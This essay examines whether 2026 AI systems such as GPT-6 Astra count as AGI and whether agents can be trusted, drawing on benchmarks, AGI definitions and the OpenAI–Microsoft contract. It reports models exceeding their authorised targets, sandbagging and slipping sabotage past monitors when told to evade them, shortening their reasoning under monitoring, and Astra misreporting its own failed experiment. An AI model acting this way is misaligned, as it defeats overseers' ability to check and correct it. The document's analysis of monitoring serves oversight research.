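Assuming that agents' errors were independent would have been badly misleading at OpenAI. If each of 1,200 agents had had a separate 1% chance of joining a break-in, the expected number joining would have been about 12. Agents that run on the same model and can talk to each other may fail together, so a second copy that checks the first adds less safety than a second person would.

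Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI turned the Hugging Face incident into a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the released product's safeguards, and that Astra never did. On OpenAI's benchmark for safe computer use, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22% for Sol and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model", and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

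A test with no failures is stronger evidence of reliability when it includes more trials. If an agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*) to the power of *n*, which drops below 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. At that 5% threshold, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion, the aviation target for catastrophic errors per flight hour, takes about three billion. South Park Commons' *Trusting Your Agent Is Overrated* describes a hypothetical agent that does the right thing 97 times, which is not enough to rule out a 3% failure rate, and then confidently sends the wrong email to the firm's most important customer.

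The trials also have to resemble the agent's later work. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its safety tests. The card now explains how the Hugging Face test relates to Astra's training and warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This warning fairly describes the limits of any such test and is much more cautious than the launch announcement.

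### Being open to checking

People can inspect an agent's finished work, its actions, and often the reasoning it wrote down while working, which researchers call its chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an observer can use this evidence to predict what an agent is doing, such as whether it is cheating. As OpenAI points out, monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a lab can lose it without changing its monitors.

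This happened with Astra, whose written reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly in tests that told the model to evade its monitors. Under those instructions, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning that complicated tasks require. But simply telling the model about a monitor could lead it to shorten its written reasoning disproportionately, according to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo.

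OpenAI says the decline happened because Astra has more control over what it writes and can solve problems in fewer written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, with no written reasoning, Astra has a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The team that ran the tests had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. As that horizon grows, monitors that read models' reasoning will have less of it to check.

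The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, quoted by Axios, called the lack of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI's Pachocki expects monitoring to keep getting harder. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its reported design and taking it further. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

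Astra could well be both OpenAI's best-behaved model and its hardest to monitor, but the difficulty of monitoring it weakens some of the evidence that it behaves well. Suppose monitors caught 90% of an old model's violations but only 45% of a new model's. The number of flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. Nothing shows that this explains the drop in Astra's flags, and the test based on Hugging Face looked at what the model did, which is harder to hide than what it was thinking. Still, labs can't treat a drop in flags as proof of better behaviour while their monitors are getting worse at catching violations.

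The most serious objection to relying on trust is that a capable agent might behave well only when it is watched. Such an agent would pass every test of consistency, robustness and compliance. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can't rule this out, because a consistent and well-calibrated agent may still be pursuing goals its user wouldn't want. Evaluators can disguise their tests, but a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising them. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about a very capable agent than about a simple one.

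One response is to rely less on trust. A bank, for example, limits what each cashier can withdraw instead of relying only on their honesty. AI Trailblazers describes a system called CaMeL, which turns a user's request into code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that a malicious web page can't cause the agent to send an email. Users still have to manage the permissions, and those who face constant warnings may start to click "yes" without reading them. Bengio's proposal for AI without goals goes further by removing the agent. Limits like these restrict well-behaved agents as well as badly behaved ones, so companies will feel pressure to loosen them.

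### Can trust replace capability?

A weak system can be trustworthy. A pocket calculator is consistent, stays within its bounds and is easy to check, and an agent that refused every request would never break a rule. On the Princeton leaderboard, an agent that completes 28% of its tasks has the same reliability score, 0.76, as one that completes 47%, and someone choosing between them would want to know the difference in accuracy. Questions about trust therefore can't replace questions about capability, but the original argument doesn't depend on their doing so. Its third premise is about whether a system counts as AGI, and an employer can find out whether an agent can do the payroll without deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

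Another objection is that reliability is part of general intelligence, so a proper verdict on whether a system is AGI would partly settle whether it can be trusted. Morris and colleagues included knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that AGI requires, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat robustness in new situations as part of what the term always meant. Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model would automatically be reliable. They accept this for a model that never makes mistakes, since it would always succeed and could always be certain. But they reply that two equally accurate models that do make mistakes can fail in very different ways.

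Their reply succeeds against definitions based only on average success, but it works less well against a definition that also requires consistency and self-knowledge. Under such a definition, calling a model AGI would be informative about how it works, and the third premise would be too strong. But hardly anyone would include obedience in the definition of intelligence, since a brilliant accountant can still embezzle. Whether an agent stays within what its user authorised would therefore remain a separate question under almost any definition of AGI.

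Whether an agent can be trusted also depends on the task. The same model can be dependable at airline refunds and erratic at open-ended research, and some of the Princeton metrics aren't desirable for every task. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score highly for consistency and be useless. So "can agents be trusted?" is about as vague as "is this AGI?" until someone names the agent, the job and the acceptable rate of failure. The difference is that people can settle the question of trust for one job without agreeing about any other. An airline can require that an agent give the right refund in at least 995 of 1,000 sample cases, and two auditors would probably agree on whether it had.

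"Trustworthy" could become as vague as "AGI" if companies apply it to whole models. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most "intelligent and aligned" model, and its launch page invites users to delegate tasks "with greater confidence". Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults. The ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues have the same problem.

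The last objection concerns the gap left by the original argument. Many important effects of AI don't depend on whether anyone can trust it. Evaluators use two measures that show why. One, called pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and the other, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds every time. For an agent with an independent 50% chance of success and eight attempts, they are

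$$1 - 0.5^{8} \approx 99.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5^{8} \approx 0.4\%$$

A firm that wants eight correct refunds needs the second figure to be high. A criminal looking for one way into a network, or a lab looking for one better training method, needs only the first to be high, if they can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. An agent too unreliable to serve customers unsupervised could therefore still speed up research or do a great deal of damage.

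Forecasts of such changes need a measure of capability, and Cotra bases hers on one. In January 2026 she guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought that guess was much too low. In November she turned to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One can doubt the extrapolation, as Narayanan probably would, but better data on whether agents handle refunds consistently wouldn't settle whether it is right.

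Forecasts about jobs need measurements of both what agents can do and how reliably they do it. An agent that can do a week of an accountant's work correctly half the time may change how accountants spend their week, but a firm that can't tell when the work is correct will still employ someone to check it.

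## Can anyone judge whether AGI has been reached? GPT-6 Astra as a test case

The five views on AGI differ on whether there is a threshold at which AI becomes AGI, whether anything important depends on finding it, and whether a more capable system is also more trustworthy. GPT-6 Astra is a good case for examining the threshold, because OpenAI launched it as the start of "the AGI era" and outsiders tested it immediately. People who had seen the same results still disagreed about whether Astra was AGI. That could mean there is no threshold, or that there are several and people are using different ones. The results for Astra and its rivals mostly support the second explanation.

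### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

According to Information Age, Greg Brockman posted on launch day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of its scale. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of François Chollet's tests, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games assume only very basic knowledge, so having read most of the internet should give a model little direct help.

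ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Leaving out the players who got stuck makes the baseline a little harder to beat. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with that baseline.

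Earlier in 2026 the best models could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In September Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features. In one adapter run it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

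ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it said a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs its tests to find what AI still can't do. A perfect score therefore shows that one known gap has closed. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers "a very specific part of AGI", and that he was confident someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

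Astra does less well at a longer game. Slay the Spire is a commercial card game with a huge number of possible decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win an estimated 85%. ARC Prize's finding that Astra learns small games faster than the median member of the public can also be right, because top players are a much higher standard.

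By November, ARC-AGI-3 could no longer separate the leading models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These scores appear to come from harnesses adapted to each company's models, because the standard harness produced lower ones. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, and a later Mowshowitz post quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Which of these two models is better at the games therefore depends on the harness.

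### A model or a whole system?

The standard harness keeps only a model's own notes from one move to the next, so the model is roughly like a chess player who forgets the game after every move and has to rely on a notepad. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had made this complaint before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. For Astra the effect was even larger:

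| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. It also corrects a comparison that TNW and many others had published between Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, and Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months, so TNW's headline goes too far if it means that the model contributed little.

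ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra falls short of that, but the test is demanding. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, even though the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games, which may be harder or easier, and OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure. Still, Astra's score doesn't show that it plays worse than an ordinary person.

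Whether the adapter's score should count depends on what the adapter adds. If a harness contained a program written to solve these particular games, most of the credit would belong to the programmer. OpenAI's adapter adds only general-purpose memory, which OpenAI's products also use for other work and human players also have, so the higher score is fair for the system people actually use. Other cases are less clear. Franzen reports that in August, before Astra's release, an Nvidia system built around a language model got 100% on the public games. Developers can study those games in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a high score on games they haven't seen. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had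 no such help.

The gap between Astra's scores with the two harnesses also supports including memory in the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories, and critics could reply that a model can work around the problem. Astra lost over a third of its score without good memory, which shows how much can depend on the workaround. The adapter's memory helped Astra within a game, but that doesn't show whether Astra would remember next month what a colleague taught it today.

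### Results on paid work

Games are little help in judging whether AI meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval with that kind of test in mind. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) describes its roughly 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. Experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals, and the leading models of 2025 were already close to parity. An OpenAI researcher called the benchmark "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI".

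But GDPval is easier than a job. In one task, the model plays a police firearms trainer writing a report for the chief on buying new rifles. The model is given a description of the report, whereas a real trainer might have to find out that the chief wanted one. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the tasks come from "predominantly digital" jobs and are far from representative of the American workforce.

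Other benchmarks cover more of the job. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, according to The College Fix. AA-Briefcase gives models the kind of disorganized material found in a real office project, including thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files.

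The table below lists the most recent results in order. OpenAI itself reported all three figures for Astra, which the AGI Society collected. The other figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), and The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

| Benchmark | Work it covers | Model | Score |
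|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary software on a computer | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks from 55 occupations | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GDPx | Eleven fields chosen for their value to AI customers | Best model in early November | 12% |
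| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | Claude Fable 5 | 3% |

Someone could use the first row to argue that AI has nearly mastered office work and the last to argue that it has hardly begun. The results differ partly because they come from different models, and Claude Fable 5 came out three months before Astra. Scores on the Remote Labor Index are also rising fast. The top score was 2.5% in October 2025, and Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the following summer (The Decoder gives 16.1%), partly because of better software around the model. Astra's or Fable 5.2's score could therefore be higher.

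Much of the rest comes from how the benchmarks are scored. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 met more of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Small failures add up, as they do in long jobs. A model that independently met each of ten criteria 80% of the time would meet all ten only about 11% of the time. The passing mark also matters a lot. In an MIT study that Fortune (2026) describes, models from late 2025 produced work that a manager could use without edits in roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50% at any task length.

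A high average can also hide failure on the hardest tasks. Before Astra's release, every agent that the Berkeley team tested, including Fable 5, failed all the tasks in the top tier of Agents' Last Exam. Astra's 59.3% doesn't show whether it would do any better on them. The OSWorld figure is also limited, because OpenAI used a subset of tasks that don't require the internet. On those, OpenAI found that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

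The other big choice is which work to include. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They expect most of the money from advanced AI to come from a few fields that can afford it, such as chip design and quantitative trading, so GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That may be right for an investor, but the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" surely includes insurance. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase contains a value judgment, since what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. A nurse's work is worth more by some measures than by others, and the Charter doesn't specify which measure to use.

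### Can AI do Epoch's work?

Epoch AI avoided the problem of choosing occupations by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff graded the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

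Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) cautions that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because the models may have met the easier criteria first. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where the task called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

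In the November round, which included newer models, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the standard for employees, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder to fix these problems by asking a model to review its own drafts.

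These results don't fit OpenAI's claim at launch that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The two models are about level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks but 17 points apart on real work, which is a good reason not to judge how well models do real work from benchmarks alone.

Epoch's test has a flaw that makes AI look less capable, though. The researchers removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates it. If they remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail every task that remains. It would be more accurate to say AI could do one of twelve tasks. The standard is also high. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would reject or revise every output if a person had submitted it, but managers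 revise people's first drafts too, and the models got only one attempt. Epoch's employees are specialists, so failing to match them is good evidence against a claim that AI outperforms people at their jobs. It is much weaker evidence that AI falls short of an ordinary adult, who would probably also struggle to design a pilot experiment.

In another October test, Epoch asked whether models could invent a new machine-learning method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used a single method for comparison, so it shows little about research in general, but it suggests that the ability to prove famous theorems hasn't yet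 brought an equal ability to come up with research ideas.

### Productivity as a check

If AI outperformed people at most valuable work, one might expect to see the effect in economic data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. That rate is no sign that machines have taken over most work.

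Yet it is a weak test of the Charter's definition, which is about what systems can do and may not require anyone to use them. Suppose a system could do most jobs better than people, but firms had so far used it for only 1% of working hours and doubled the output of those hours. Total output per hour would rise by about 1%, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such a delay between capability and economic effects. The statistics also include much that has nothing to do with AI's abilities. For example, building data centres adds to economic growth even if nobody uses them well.

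Low productivity growth can therefore rule out the claim that AI already does most of the work, which few people make, but not the claim that AI could do it. A sudden jump in growth to 6% or 8% a year would be much more informative, since it would be hard to explain without a new source of labour.

### Astra and the older tests of intelligence

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence proposed over many decades. It found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that this problem is older than today's models. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test named after Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain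 from the machine's design.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra itself on these or on several other abilities on the list. Astra's scores on the tests it did take ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields.

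The AGI Society's most useful conclusion from the comparison is that abilities shown by several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and had been the subject of a famous open problem. The proof was easy to see as further evidence for the AGI era, but OpenAI had used an unreleased model more capable than Astra to find it. Astra then put the proof into a formal language and verified it.

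This matters because generality is about what a single system can do. If one program wins at chess, another translates and a third predicts how proteins fold, nobody has built a general machine. A company could reply that it can connect its systems and send each request to the best one, giving users a single general system. That is a fair reply once the company has done it. The Charter uses the plural, "highly autonomous systems", so it may allow several specialised systems to count together. Most other definitions don't, and Marcus and Brundage explicitly ruled it out for their bet.

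The same rule applies to criticism of Astra. Critics should not count Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index as a failure of Astra's, just as promoters should not credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof. Models also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at software engineering. A critic who combined the leading models' worst results could make all of them look worse than any of them is, and a promoter could use their best results to make them all look better.

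### A verdict for each definition

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI in work and education, followed a better procedure. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) first defined AGI, roughly as AI that matches the majority of human experts at most mental work done on a computer, and only then judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer through simple errors or made-up facts.

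The table applies the same procedure to nine definitions. The evidence comes from different models, so "met" means at least one system appears to qualify, and "not met" means no system has been shown to qualify. "Undecidable as worded" means reasonable readings of the definition lead to opposite answers.

| Definition | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: passes for human in conversation | Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of five-minute games | Without a persona, it fell to 36% | Met |
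| Chen and colleagues: almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, with no exact threshold | Astra handles expert mathematics, office software and unfamiliar games | Poor judgment in open-ended work | Met |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI: equals the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Near parity with professionals on GDPval | 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index | Undecidable as worded |
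| OpenAI's looser wording: "generally smarter than humans" | 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath tier | Astra's misreading of its own failed experiment | Undecidable as worded |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | No model met Epoch's standard for employees | Not met |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Fable 5.1 didn't learn Epoch's chart style from many examples | Not met |
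| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten mental domains | GPT-5's full marks for mathematics, reading and writing | GPT-5's zero for storing new memories | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten listed tasks | AI can put major proofs into a form that a computer can check | No single system has demonstrated eight | Not met |
| Hassabis: everything human brains have achieved | Proofs of famous mathematical problems | 15% of the gain from a human-made machine-learning method | Not met |

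The Charter's definition is vague, but that prevents a firm verdict only when a system is near the boundary. We can tell that a man with a full head of hair isn't bald without knowing exactly how many hairs a bald man can have. The word "most" in the definition means at least more than half. The best published rate on complete freelance projects is about 16%, and on Epoch's tasks it is one in twelve at best. The definition also doesn't exclude plumbing, nursing or building work, where robots do very little. If AI matched professionals on half of all remote projects, the exact wording would start to matter a great deal.

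Competent AGI is different because AI is near the boundary. Models were already close to skilled adults on the short, well-specified tasks in GDPval, but were much worse than professionals on whole projects. Morris and colleagues didn't specify which kind of task to count. Competent AGI has probably arrived if short tasks are what count, but it hasn't if whole projects are. An agreed list of tasks, with scores for Astra and a sample of skilled adults, would settle the question.

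No observation would settle whether a system is "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans OpenAI has in mind, what the system has to be smarter at, and what tools and memory it may use. Until someone answers these questions, people can treat either Astra's mathematics or its mistakes with the pilot experiment as decisive. OpenAI would have to change the definition to make the question answerable.

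The two positive verdicts are fairly secure, but each could change. AI would no longer pass for human in any demanding sense if experienced judges, given an hour instead of five minutes, could reliably identify the machine. The verdict under Chen and colleagues' definition would be in doubt if researchers found a large class of everyday mental tasks that most adults can do and the best models fail, however the tasks are presented. Failing at one trivial thing that an eight-year-old can do, as Walsh describes, wouldn't be enough, because "almost all" allows for exceptions.

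AI would clearly meet the Charter's definition if, without help, it outperformed current workers on more than half of the work in a benchmark that sampled the whole economy, including physical jobs. A score above 50% on the Remote Labor Index would show this only for freelance computer work. ARC Prize's definition requires a test of learning outside small games. Epoch's test is close to that, since the models start with what a new employee gets. If a model learned all of Epoch's tasks as quickly as a new employee does, it would be hard to maintain that people learn more efficiently, although the "any skill" in ARC Prize's definition covers far more than Epoch's tasks.

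Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a model has reached AGI if it scores 100% in every domain. Memory is the first domain to test, for instance by checking whether a model still formats documents the way a user taught it a week earlier, without looking anything up. Marcus and Brundage's criterion is met when their panel of judges accepts that one system has completed eight of the ten tasks, which could happen before some of the other definitions are met. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which is strong evidence on one of the four hardest tasks. But nobody has yet tested a 2026 model on all ten.

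No single result could show that an AI meets Hassabis's definition, because the definition requires "all" the abilities people have, and lacking one is enough to fail. If an AI came up with a theory as original as general relativity, it would close the gap he talks about most, but someone could still ask whether it had founded a new style of art or could play tennis.

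## What happened when contracts, charters and forecasts depended on AGI

Whether the AI of late 2026 counts as AGI depends on the definition, and for most people the answer makes little difference. But for almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI also promised to help a competitor that got close to AGI first, Elon Musk sued the company over its AGI mission, and forecasters predicted when AGI would arrive. In each case someone was supposed to decide what the term meant, but people usually found a way to avoid deciding.

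### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI itself. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from July 2019 on.

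The public first saw the contract in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so OpenAI couldn't have reached AGI by counting several specialised programs together. OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived, and OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, since it would then keep its most valuable technology for itself.

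The clause fitted an unusual view of investment. A 2018 term sheet, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, advised investors to think of their money as a donation because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Musk testified that the for-profit arm was supposed to have a profit limit and to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had an interest in remembering it that way, but the licence for pre-AGI technology is consistent with his account.

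In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024 and quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the older test, so the systems would still have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer declare AGI based only on its opinion of a model's abilities.

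This change favoured Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, according to its planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion. That target may be unrelated to the profit test, but the test worked much like a guarantee of repayment, because OpenAI couldn't withdraw its technology until the technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full.

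The profit test was a poor test of intelligence, because a very general system could fail it if rivals sold something similar and competition drove down the price. Judging a system's "ability" to generate profits also requires a forecast, and the companies could have argued about that as long as about "most economically valuable work". At the time, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the clause already mattered much less.

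The next version came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm with Microsoft's support. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) didn't give the panel's members, who would choose them, or what test they would apply. It was more exact about the consequences. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would end four other things:

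- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology
- the exclusive right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to host the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models
- Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030
- the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft

OpenAI therefore still had the most to gain from a declaration, though Microsoft would now lose income and exclusivity rather than access to the models. A declaration would also have helped Microsoft in one way. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI, but only within a limit on computing power until AGI had been "declared". The announcement used "verifies" for the revenue share and "declared" for this limit so, read literally, it meant OpenAI could have lifted the limit by declaring AGI before the panel had met.

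On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Two months later, they had dropped the clause. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The clause's removal had little to do with any dispute about intelligence. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves.

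Those terms, which Microsoft published on April 27, don't mention AGI. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, but no longer pays anything in return. Both Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman confirmed this in September.

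OpenAI could now sell anywhere, and the amount it owed Microsoft was capped. Microsoft gave up exclusivity but no longer risked losing its payments early. It also needed exclusivity less than it had in 2019. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, and Foley notes that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, while Microsoft was also working with Anthropic.

### Would the "AGI era" have cost anyone money?

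Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch weren't a formal declaration of AGI. But suppose OpenAI's board had made one that day, under each version of the contract.

| Version | Who decided | Test | Effect of a declaration in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
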